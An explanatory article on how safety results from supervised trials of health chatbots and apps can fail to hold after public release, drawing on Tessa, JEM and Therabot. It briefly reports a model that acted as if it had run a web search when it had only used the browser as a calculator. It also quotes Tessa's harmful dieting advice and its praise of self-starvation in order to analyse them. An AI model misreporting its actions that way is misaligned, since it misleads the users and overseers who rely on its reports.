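# How safety shown in supervised studies can be lost in unsupervised deployment

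## What a safety result from a study covers

Makers of medical devices, mental health apps and chatbots usually test a product on a limited number of people before they offer it to everyone. The trial produces a safety result, which is either a count of the harms that occurred or a finding that none did. Whoever decides on release must then judge how much of that result will hold in ordinary use. This is hard because researchers choose who takes part, tell participants how to use the product, limit how long they use it, and often step in when something goes wrong. A low count of harms can be due as much to these arrangements as to the product.

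A research prototype is a system that researchers build and run to study it, before anyone offers it to the public. Unsupervised deployment is public use with no one watching each interaction and able to step in. A study condition is anything the study supplied that release may remove, such as staff, applicant screening, reminders or a time limit. A person's exposure is how much they use the system, counted in messages, sessions or months.

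In computer science, a safety property traditionally states that something bad will never happen, as the survey *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) explains. A trial on people cannot establish that a harm will never happen, so a safety property for a trial states that a given harm stays below a given rate under stated conditions. An example is "Fewer than 1 user in 1,000 receives dangerous dietary advice in a month, when a clinician reads every conversation the same day." Without the condition about the clinician, this is a different claim, and a study that employed the clinician has not tested it.

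Researchers record harms as adverse events, meaning any harmful occurrence while a product is being studied or used, whether or not the product caused it. The US rule for drug trials, *IND safety reporting* in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), likewise covers events "whether or not considered drug related". The definition is deliberately broad because it is often impossible to tell what caused a single event, but comparing groups may show that one had more events than the other. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* (Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone, 2024) describes a review of 23 trials of mental health software, only 26% of which gave the number of adverse events in their main findings. If a published trial mentions no harm, the researchers may not have counted adverse events.

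### The system and its surroundings

Safety engineers treat safety as a property of a product, its users and its setting combined. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. One subsystem new to that airliner had already performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46, and Boeing cited this record to regulators. But the record covered only the tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, pilots were not told about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

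A chatbot can perform much worse when people use it than when it is tested alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three language models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They also recruited 1,298 people in the UK to work through the same scenarios, some with help from one of these models. The people with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who used a search engine or any other method they liked. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current products. Measuring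 the gap for a newer model would still require testing it with users.

Smaller differences in setting matter too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI fed real conversations from an earlier model to an unreleased one to predict how often it would misbehave after release. Most of their predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But they greatly underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to mismatches between the test software and the live service, although both ran the same model.

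### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers call a treatment's results under study conditions its efficacy and its results in ordinary use its effectiveness. According to *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*, the health promotion researcher Brian Flay defined the two kinds of trial in 1986. An efficacy trial tests whether a treatment does more good than harm under optimum conditions, and an effectiveness trial tests whether it does so under real-world conditions. Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Tempering implementation optimism*, summarize the two questions as "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?"

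Most trials resemble ordinary practice in some ways and differ from it in others. PRECIS-2, a tool for describing clinical trials, rates them on nine domains, including how closely the participants resemble ordinary patients, whether the clinic used its usual resources, how strictly participants had to follow the treatment, and whether monitoring went beyond usual care. Nilsen and colleagues point out that even effectiveness trials often bring in extra money, training and monitoring. People may also behave differently just because they know they are being studied.

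The distinction is most familiar from the study of benefits, and for harms the logic partly reverses. An efficacy trial tests a treatment under optimum conditions, so a treatment that does no good there is unlikely to do any elsewhere. The same conditions tend to reduce harm. Harm that occurs while staff are watching will therefore probably also occur after release, but a study in which nobody is harmed leaves the rate of harm without staff unknown. A supervised study can thus give strong grounds for stopping a release but only weaker grounds for going ahead.

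### Conditions that can hide harm

Six features of studies deserve particular attention:

- Staff who intervene, as they did in the trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, can stop a failure before it hurts anyone, and the failure then never enters the count of harms.
- Screening by exclusion criteria, the rules that keep certain people out of a study, can remove the very people whom the system is most likely to harm.
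- With few participants, a harm that strikes one user in several thousand will probably strike nobody.
- Short use leaves no time for harms that build up over months or appear only late in a long conversation.
- A fixed version keeps out any harm that arrives with a later change to the software, as with Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that gave dieting advice in a version researchers had not tested.
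- Cooperative or simulated users seldom send the confused, angry or incomplete messages on which a system is most likely to fail.

Mental health studies often screen participants. Of the 23 trials in the review that Hall and colleagues describe, 13 excluded people with more serious and enduring illness. Hall and colleagues consider a restricted sample right for a first trial, but ask that the larger trials before a wide release include the people who will use the product. Those people can be much more ill than the designers intended. Fleming, Lucassen and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide Implementation of Unguided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adolescent Depression*, followed the public release in New Zealand of SPARX, a computer game that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy techniques to adolescents with mild to moderate depression. Among those who started the game and completed its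 symptom questionnaire, 46.7% had symptoms above that range.

Small samples can miss rare failures in software tests, just as they can in trials on people. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. Williams and colleagues concede that their method, run on a million conversations, would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion conversations would have about a hundred such failures.

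The developer may not be able to keep the version fixed. Many products run on a language model that belongs to another company, which can update it at any time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this as one reason why a certificate for such a product may not last. The model is also only one part of what the user interacts with. Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities*, add the interface, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the safety filters and the setting. If researchers write only that they "tested ChatGPT", readers cannot tell which combination the result covers.

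Volunteers in a trial may be more willing than the public to do as the researchers ask, a bias that *e-Mental Health Program Usage Patterns in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues, 2021) set out to examine. Many studies of chatbots have no volunteers. Birk and colleagues cite a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health, 83% of which consisted of prompts with no human participants. Other researchers have a second language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulated users with 451 real people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users were "excessively cooperative". They supplied all their details at the start and did not push back when the system made mistakes, and the system succeeded more often with them than with people. However, *Lost in Simulation*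 (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users overstated a system's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones.

### The basic accounting

A short formula connects these conditions to the amount of harm a release should produce on average:

expected harmful failures = users × interactions per user × failures per interaction × share of failures not caught

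A failure here is something the system does that will harm the user unless somebody stops it. An interaction can be a message, a session or a conversation, as long as the failure rate uses the same unit. If groups of users differ in any of these quantities, the total is the sum of the products for each group.

The numbers in this example are invented. In a study, 100 users have 50 conversations each, and the system fails in 1 conversation in 2,000, which gives 2.5 failures over the 5,000 conversations. Staff catch 90% of failures, so 0.25 go uncaught. The developer then releases the same system to a million users, who also have 50 conversations each, but without staff. It fails 25,000 times, and nobody catches the failures.

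Now suppose the study screened out a kind of person who makes up 5% of the public and has a failure rate ten times higher than other users. These 50,000 users account for 12,500 failures and the other 950,000 for 23,750, a total of 36,250. If everyone also uses the system twice as much as the participants did, the total doubles to 72,500.

| Invented case | Uncaught failures | Per 1,000 users | Multiple of the study's rate |
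|---|---|---|---|
| Study of 100 users, staff catch 90% | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Release to a million users, no staff | 25,000 | 25 | 10 |
| The same, with 5% of users at ten times the failure rate | 36,250 | 36.25 | 14.5 |
| The same, with use doubled | 72,500 | 72.5 | 29 |

The system itself has not changed, and it still fails in 1 in 2,000 conversations with the kind of person who took part in the study. The factor of 29 is the product of 10 for the missing staff, 1.45 for the different mix of users and 2 for the extra use. The size of the public affects only the total, not this factor.

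If failures occur independently of one another, about 78 in 100 studies like this one would record no uncaught failures. The researchers could then apply the rule of three, which says that a harm seen in none of n cases has a true rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, and report that fewer than about 3 users in 100 come to harm. That limit is valid for the study's conditions, but the release in the last row of the table drops those conditions and produces more than 7 uncaught failures per 100 users.

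Average use can be misleading because the people at greatest risk may also be the heaviest users. Suppose the vulnerable 5% in the example have 250 conversations each, while everyone else stays at 50. Average use rises by only a fifth, from 50 conversations to 60, but the total comes to 86,250, more than when everyone's use doubled. Real use is at least this uneven. Birk and colleagues cite data from more than 6,000 young people in the United States whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, while a small group spent more than 40 minutes.

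Under the formula, a release can also lower risk. If the public in the example had 5 conversations each instead of 50, and the same failure rate as the participants, the rate of uncaught failures per user without staff would equal the study's rate with staff. With fewer than 5 conversations each, it would be lower. Use does sometimes fall this much. Fleming and colleagues report that 60% of the participants assigned to SPARX in its original trial completed all seven modules, compared with only 3.1% of the 13,564 adolescents who started the public version. The public version also added protections, including a dedicated telephone and text line and extra prompts to seek help for users whose scores were high or getting worse. But people who leave after one module also miss most of the treatment.

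## Comparing the released system with the one that was studied

The simplest way to start judging how far a safety result will carry over to a release is to list the differences by describing the study and the release side by side under five headings: software version, users, staff, purpose and setting. The version includes everything that can alter a reply, such as scripts, filters and any underlying model. The staff entry covers who reads conversations, how soon they read them and what they can do about a fault. The purpose is what the operator tells people the product is for. The setting includes how people reach the product and what other help they have. The entries should come from records, such as a version number or a staff rota, because the people responsible for a release can be wrong about what they are running.

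Researchers studied a version of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, that sent replies written by experts. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put Tessa on its website in 2022. NEDA withdrew it in May 2023, after Tessa gave weight-loss advice to a woman who had asked how it supported people with eating disorders. By then Tessa could also compose its own replies, which NEDA said it had not known.

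### The version that researchers studied

Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive, which the researchers adapted from an older online programme with human moderators. The moderators improved results but cost too much for wide use, so the researchers tried a chatbot instead. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software. The course had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as critical comments, healthy eating and bingeing. Tessa started the conversations in a fixed order.

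The researchers described Tessa as a scripted chatbot, which can send only replies written in advance. But it used some AI to classify each user message as positive, negative or unsure, so that the software could pick a suitable script. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the faults that the team found and fixed while developing Tessa. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments. Seven members of the team divided up the transcripts and read them every month from December to May, which took at most 60 hours in total. They had no scoring rubric. Each reviewer flagged whatever looked wrong, and the group agreed on a solution.

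Some of the faults were potentially harmful. The team had scripted a lot of praise to keep users going, and Tessa sometimes sent it in reply to alarming statements. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that the user could recall feeling confident. Another user, asked for a small healthy-eating goal, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back for the hard work. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The new reply to the eating goal thanked the user for thinking about it, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it still didn't address the plan not to eat.

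The team's own changes caused some of the technical faults. In January 2020 they added a reminder for all users who had not entered an ID, and afterwards some people could not unsubscribe. From 10 March, they found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments. They still recommend reading transcripts regularly after a chatbot is "finalized", because any later change can introduce a new fault.

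Nobody watched these conversations live, so the review could not help the user who received praise for a plan not to eat. It protected later users, because nobody would receive the old wording once the team had rewritten a script. The reviewers covered more than 150,000 lines, at least 2,500 an hour, which was probably feasible only because a scripted chatbot repeats itself so much. A generative chatbot composes new replies with a language model, so its reviewers would have to read each reply afresh and would have no script to correct when they found a bad one.

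Only 210 of these users completed the screening survey, which excluded anyone who screened positive for a clinical or subclinical eating disorder. The other 2,199 came through social media and were not screened. Some of them were anonymous, and the researchers had no demographic data for the sample as a whole. Some of the unscreened users may well have had an eating disorder, but the study cannot show how many did or how Tessa's replies affected them.

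The team also ran a randomized trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2022). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa (352) or a waiting list (348) and followed them for six months. Concern about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, with a small effect of about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months. Overall eating-disorder symptoms fell more at three months, by 0.29 standard deviations, but the difference was no longer significant at six. The groups did not differ in how far they had adopted thinness as an ideal, or in depression or anxiety.

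In the result most relevant to safety, the odds of staying below the threshold for an eating disorder were 2.37 times as high with Tessa at three months and 2.13 times as high at six. This is good evidence that the scripted course did not, on average, push women like those in the trial towards an eating disorder. However, a few people could still have got worse, and the trial's abstract does not mention adverse events. The trial also provides no evidence about replies outside the scripts.

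### From launch to withdrawal

NEDA, which had helped fund the research, launched Tessa on its website in February 2022, about two months after the trial's results came out. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led the trial, told the medical news site MDedge that this was the fastest move from research to practice she had ever seen. Accounts differ on whom Tessa was for. Before the launch, MDedge reported that NEDA would offer it both to people at high risk of an eating disorder and to people who screened positive for one. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA offered it to at-risk visitors but not to people deemed to have a disorder.

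Later in 2022, Cass gave Tessa what it called an enhanced question and answer feature, which used generative AI to write new replies. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says that the change was part of NEDA's contract, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both could be right, since a contract can allow upgrades in general terms without requiring the supplier to announce each one, but the press reports do not quote the contract.

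There were warnings before May 2023. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder organisation, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. The wording was soon gone. Rauws says it was scripted text, not generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported a reply from the generative feature that broke its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means.

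On 31 March 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff that it would wind down the telephone and online service and expected to move to Tessa around 1 June. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, and many of them were suicidal, suffering abuse or in a medical emergency. NEDA later said it had never intended Tessa to replace the helpline.

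In May, NEDA was still describing the chatbot that the researchers had built. A spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot* that Tessa "can't go off script". In Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*, NEDA cited a test on 700 women as evidence for the service and said that 375 of them had rated Tessa 100% helpful. If that test was the randomized trial, the figure of 375 cannot be right, because only 352 women in the trial were assigned to Tessa.

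Sharon Maxwell, a consultant with a long history of anorexia, tried Tessa because she had heard about the helpline's closure. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she asked for healthy eating tips and whether she could lose weight safely without setting off her eating disorder. Tessa said yes and recommended a daily calorie deficit, a weekly rate of weight loss, calorie counting and regular weigh-ins. A psychologist, Alexis Conason, then tried Tessa and got similar advice. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell had sent it screenshots.

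Cass later counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over that holiday weekend, Thompson told The Wall Street Journal (*A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders*, 2023). That is 1 in 1,000, or more if only Tessa's replies are counted, since the 25,000 presumably included users' messages. Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaint, but NEDA had forwarded Ostroff's complaint seven months earlier.

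### How much the upgrade explains

The generative feature probably explains at least the advice that Maxwell received. When a user asked the original version of Tessa something its scripts did not cover, it usually gave a stock reply that it had no answer, and a request for weight-loss tips would most likely have received only that reply. Fitzsimmons-Craft says that her team did not write the advice. The commentary *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* cites the case as evidence that AI models can fail "despite" validation in randomized trials, but the trial had validated a version without this feature.

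However, the upgrade cannot explain Tessa's praise of self-starvation in 2019 and 2020, when every reply was scripted. If Rauws is right about the October 2022 complaint, the upgrade cannot explain that either. Scripted replies can all be checked in advance, but a reply that seems harmless on its own can be harmful when it follows a message its writers did not expect.

The two versions differ partly in how such faults can be found. Before launch, an expert can read every script, and reviewers can look for user messages that would make one inappropriate. A generative feature has no complete list of replies to read. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that Cass's feature drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers, and that the weight-loss advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. These measures did not prevent it from giving advice that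 was wrong for the people on NEDA's website.

Whether the advice was dangerous depended on who received it. Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that the recommended rate of weight loss is generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but inappropriate for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. The same reply that alarmed Maxwell could therefore have passed a test on the general public. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) wrote 11,712 prompts that combined what a user reveals with what the user asks for. Some were neutral, while others mentioned an eating disorder, gave a misleading reason for asking or requested a very restrictive diet. A clinician rated 268 of the replies from three small language models. Up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. The clinician was a co-author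 and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these rates should not be applied to the best current chatbots, let alone to Tessa. Still, a chatbot's failure rate can more than double if the people who use it after release differ from those in the study and ask for different things.

The effect of the change in users is harder to judge in Tessa's case. The screening survey excluded people with eating disorders, but most people in the transcript study never took the survey.

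The new feature invited users to ask their own questions, which may have been the bigger change. In the studies, Tessa led the conversation and users mostly answered its prompts. NEDA told the news site VentureBeat that "bad actors" had tried to trick Tessa over the weekend. Some may have, but Maxwell asked questions that anybody recovering from an eating disorder might ask.

The advice came from software already in place, so the plan to close the helpline cannot have caused it. The plan helped expose the problem, because the news coverage led people to test Tessa. If NEDA had gone ahead, the plan would also have increased the risk by steering people in crisis towards a course that the researchers had designed for prevention.

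The fault probably lasted longer because the researchers were no longer reviewing messages. Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in developing Tessa, and Rauws said Cass fixed flaws less than an hour after users pointed them out. In the study, each reviewer had read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month. At the weekend's rate of 1 unhealthy message in 1,000, a single reviewer would have seen four or five a month. The rate in ordinary traffic may have been lower, since many of the weekend's visitors were deliberately asking about weight loss. Even so, a reviewer reading for a few hours a month would have had a fair chance of finding the problem before Maxwell did, though probably not in time to protect the first person who received the advice.

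NEDA and Cass have not said whether anyone regularly read transcripts after the launch, or how many people received weight-loss advice before that weekend. Nobody followed up with the users, so no one can say whether any of them became ill or got worse as a result. The date of the upgrade is too vague to show whether it came before or after the October complaint.

Cass's logs might settle part of this. Between February 2022 and the upgrade, the public apparently used the scripted version without the researchers' monthly review. Harmful replies from those months would show what the new users and the missing review contributed without generative AI. Cass could also isolate the effect of the software by putting the same set of users' questions to both versions and having clinicians compare the replies.

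### A scripted chatbot in public use

JEM, a scripted chatbot that offers information and short exercises on body image and eating disorders, provides an example of evidence from a release itself. Its websites warned users that no human was monitoring it. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated its first six months of public use in each country. There were 6,862 sessions in Australia in 2023 and 1,332 in Canada in 2024 and 2025, and users reported no adverse events. In both countries, more than half of those who answered the main survey said they had come because they thought they might have an eating disorder, so JEM was reaching the kind of person Tessa's screening survey excluded.

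This evaluation covered the released version of JEM, with the same users and setting, so it avoids most of the mismatches in Tessa's case. But it measured harm poorly. Its main results come from 230 people who chose to answer a survey, about 3 for every 100 sessions, and someone whom JEM had upset may have closed the page without answering. The survey asked about satisfaction, ease of use and whether people had found what they wanted, but not specifically about harm. It would therefore be wrong to apply the rule of three to the 230 answers and conclude that JEM harms fewer than 1.3% of its users.

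Other users rated their mood before and after an exercise, and on average their anxiety fell. Between 25% and 30% of those who started these surveys did not finish, and Sharp and colleagues analysed only completed ones, so the results exclude anyone who felt worse and left partway through. They acknowledge that they did not assess all safety outcomes. JEM's developers also released it without a randomized trial because they were hurrying to make it available during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its record is consistent with scripted chatbots being safer than generative ones for this group, but the evidence is too weak to establish that.

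### The comparison and a rule for reopening it

The table makes this comparison for Tessa. Readers can reuse it for another system by replacing the two middle columns and then filling the last one with whatever the study leaves untested.

| What to record | Tessa in the studies | Tessa in May 2023 | What the studies leave untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version: what can alter a reply, and who can change it | Experts' scripts, which the researchers could edit; AI that sorted messages by tone | Scripts plus generated replies, under Cass's control | Every generated reply |
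| Users: who gets in, and whom screening keeps out | Women at high risk in the trial; mostly unscreened people from social media in the transcript study | Visitors to NEDA's website, including people with a history of eating disorders | Effects on people who have an eating disorder |
| Staff: who reads conversations, how soon, and what they can do | Seven reviewers, monthly, who had faulty replies rewritten | Cass fixed faults that people reported; regular review unknown | Safety without regular review |
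| Purpose: what the operator says the product is for | An eight-conversation prevention course | The course and answers to open questions, with a larger role planned | Use for open questions or in place of a helpline |
| Setting: how people arrive, and what other help they have | A research project that referred people with a likely disorder to treatment and to NEDA's helpline | The website of a charity that was closing its helpline | Safety without the helpline |

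A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its owner should reopen it before any change that allows a kind of reply, user or use the study did not include, or removes a protection the study had. Under this rule, NEDA would have reopened Tessa's safety case for the launch, which ended the researchers' monthly review, and again for the generative feature. It would also have reopened the case for the helpline plan, even though that plan changed no software.

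Rewording a single script would not meet this test, but it would still call for repeating the standard checks and reading the next transcripts, because even a reminder stopped some of Tessa's users from unsubscribing. Reopening a case does not always require another randomized trial. For the generative feature, NEDA could have begun by having eating-disorder clinicians write a few hundred questions about food and weight and read the answers. If the clinicians had found even one reply like those Maxwell received, NEDA could have kept the feature switched off.

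The rule works only if the owner hears about changes in time. In *Preventing Another Tessa*, Reddy and Reddy (2025) attribute the failure partly to weak control over changes, including supplier updates, and call for version records and a way to roll back. They describe the failing version as purely scripted, which Rauws's account contradicts, but the remedy suits chatbots whether or not they are purely scripted. A contract can require the supplier to announce each change, wait for written approval and keep the previous version ready to restore. A small developer may be unable to get these terms from its language model provider, and updates to language models can change their behaviour considerably, as the GPT-4o update of 2025 did. The developer can at least rerun its own tests on a schedule and switch the product off if the results get worse.

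## Measuring what the study's staff prevented

Tessa's reviewers read transcripts once a month, so their corrections protected only later users. In some trials, staff watch more closely and act within minutes or hours. They correct bad replies, contact people who may be in danger, help users who have misunderstood something, and remind people to continue. Participants who know that a researcher is reading may also write more carefully or persist for longer. All of this can lower the count of harms, and readers cannot tell by how much unless the researchers also count what their staff did.

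Few researchers measure what their study's staff prevented. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of such chatbots and found only two that described a formal process for recording adverse events. One was the trial of Therabot, which also had the closest human supervision of the 21.

### The Therabot trial

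Therabot is a generative chatbot that offers cognitive behavioural therapy by text message. A team at Dartmouth College began work on it in 2019, training existing language models further on therapy dialogues that the team's experts had written. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues at Dartmouth then ran a randomized trial and published the results in March 2025. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 US adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, but excluded the most severely ill. They gave 106 participants Therabot immediately and put the other 104 on an eight-week waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for the first four weeks. For the next four weeks, users could still use it but received no prompts.

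According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), depression scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group after four weeks and by 2.63 on the waiting list. Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also fell significantly more with Therabot, and all three scores remained lower at eight weeks. Dartmouth's own announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, gives average reductions within the Therabot group of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, since depression scores on the waiting list fell by more than two-fifths as much.

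Participants who used Therabot sent it 260 messages on average over about six hours, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. In *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, a podcast interview with Hepburn, Nicholas Jacobson, who leads Therabot's development, explains that the team monitored every message in near real time, whether or not the risk-detection software had flagged it. When the software detected a crisis, the app flashed a button that connected the user to emergency services and crisis lines, and it paged the team. A staff member would then call or text the participant, according to Hepburn's article *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. If Therabot sent something inappropriate, such as medical advice, the team contacted the participant to correct it.

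Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot another 13 times. Olisaeloka and colleagues count the inappropriate replies behind the 13 corrections as adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026), a pilot study of another chatbot, reports that the same trial "noted no adverse events", a description that omits the 28 times staff stepped in.

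### From staff actions to rates

About 95% of the 106 participants, or 101 people, used Therabot at least once. They sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. The last column of this table applies the trial's rates to a million similar users over a similar period.

| Staff action | Times in the trial | Per 100 users | User messages per action | Per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
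| Intervened over a safety concern | 15 | 14 | 1,750 | 140,000 |
| Corrected the chatbot | 13 | 12 | 2,000 | 120,000 |
| Both | 28 | 26 | 940 | 260,000 |

The rates are rough because the counts are small. If the 28 actions were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 38 per 100 users, or 180,000 to 380,000 per million. It would be wider if a few participants accounted for several actions each. Therabot also ran on versions of Falcon and Llama 2, which are now old, and a newer model might need correcting more or less often.

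A million such users would send about 250 million messages. If reviewing each message and its reply took ten seconds, more than 2,100 people would have to work full time for eight weeks to review them all. Olisaeloka and colleagues think manually reviewing every interaction is unlikely to scale. Jacobson told Hepburn that later trials would rely more on automatic classifiers, though people would still oversee them.

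Nobody knows what would have happened if the staff had done nothing, so these figures do not predict how many people would have been injured. Some of the people they contacted may have been in no immediate danger, since Jacobson says the software sometimes flagged users who mentioned thoughts of death but had no intention of acting on them. Others might have pressed the crisis button or turned to a friend. Depression also causes suicidal thoughts in people who have never used a chatbot, so the 15 safety interventions are evidence that participants needed help, not that Therabot had harmed them. The 13 corrections concern Therabot's own faults, but a user may ignore bad medical advice or never have a reason to follow it.

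The staff may also have missed some faults. They corrected about 1 reply in 2,000, so a reviewer spending ten seconds on each exchange would come across one that needed correcting about every five and a half hours. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. The number of corrections also depends on how bad a reply had to be before staff corrected it. Jacobson told Dartmouth that more than 90% of replies from earlier versions of Therabot had followed best practice, so far more than 1 in 2,000 of those replies could have been poor. Therabot may have improved a great deal before the trial, but it is also likely that staff corrected only the replies that seemed risky.

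The symptom results were also partly due to how the study was run. Staff contacted at most 28 of the 106 participants in these interventions, probably too few to explain most of the difference from the waiting list. But everyone with the app received the daily prompts, and they may also have been reassured by having a research team behind it.

### Guided and unguided programmes

For two decades, researchers have compared mental health programmes with and without human contact, mostly using online courses with fixed content. They call a programme guided if someone, such as a therapist or trained layperson, is regularly in touch with the user, and unguided if nobody is.

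Human guidance usually makes a programme more effective. *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes* (2022), a meta-analysis, found that programmes with a human guide worked better than those without one, even when the guide was not a clinician. For eating disorders, *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (2025) found a small advantage for guidance in direct comparisons, of 0.26 standard deviations. However, in a trial with university students, *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students* (2024), those with a human guide completed more sessions than those with a computer guide, but their symptoms did not improve significantly more.

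The evidence on dropout is mixed. *Human contact in internet-based interventions for depression* (2023) describes high dropout as a common problem of unguided programmes. However, the eating-disorder meta-analysis pooled 11 direct comparisons and found almost identical odds of dropping out with and without guidance (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.44). That interval is wide enough to include a difference that would matter in practice.

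For safety, the most useful outcome is how many people get worse. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (2018) combined individual data on 3,805 adults with depressive symptoms from 13 trials. Symptoms worsened by a clinically significant amount in 5.8% of those who used an unguided programme and 9.1% of the controls. Outside randomized trials, *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* (2024) found that 3.8% of users got worse, with cases in all its formats, from more guided to less guided. A meta-analysis of online therapy in routine care, *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* (2020), found that 2.9% got worse, though fewer than half of its studies reported on worsening. The populations and measures differ too much for these percentages to show whether guidance prevents worsening,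 but they give some reassurance that people can work through a fixed course alone without getting worse more often than they would have otherwise.

This reassurance does not extend to generative chatbots. Guides in a fixed course mainly encourage users and answer questions. The course generates no new replies for them to correct, so comparing guided and unguided courses cannot show what happens when nobody corrects a chatbot.

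Even in an unguided trial, staff may have contact with participants. *The effectiveness of self-guided interventions in adults with depressive symptoms* (2024) found larger benefits in trials where a person had screened the participants at entry. The paper suggests that this contact made participants feel accountable to someone. An app that replaces the interview with an online form could therefore lose some of its effect, although both versions count as unguided. GET.ON also has a procedure for referring people whose symptoms worsen to more intensive care, and a developer who copied only the course would leave out that protection.

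### When users leave early

People abandon mental health apps quickly outside studies. Only 4% of those who download one are still using it 15 days later, according to a 2022 paper in *JMIR Human Factors* cited by Hepburn. That figure predates generative chatbots, which may keep people using them for longer. More recent results from other digital programmes still show a steep drop. Only 3.1% of adolescents finished the public version of SPARX, and GET.ON's evaluation found lower adherence than in randomized trials. Therabot's participants used it on 24 days on average, but the app prompted them daily for the first 28 days. Valley News (2026) reported that Therabot still existed only inside approved studies in August 2026, so there was no public release to compare this with.

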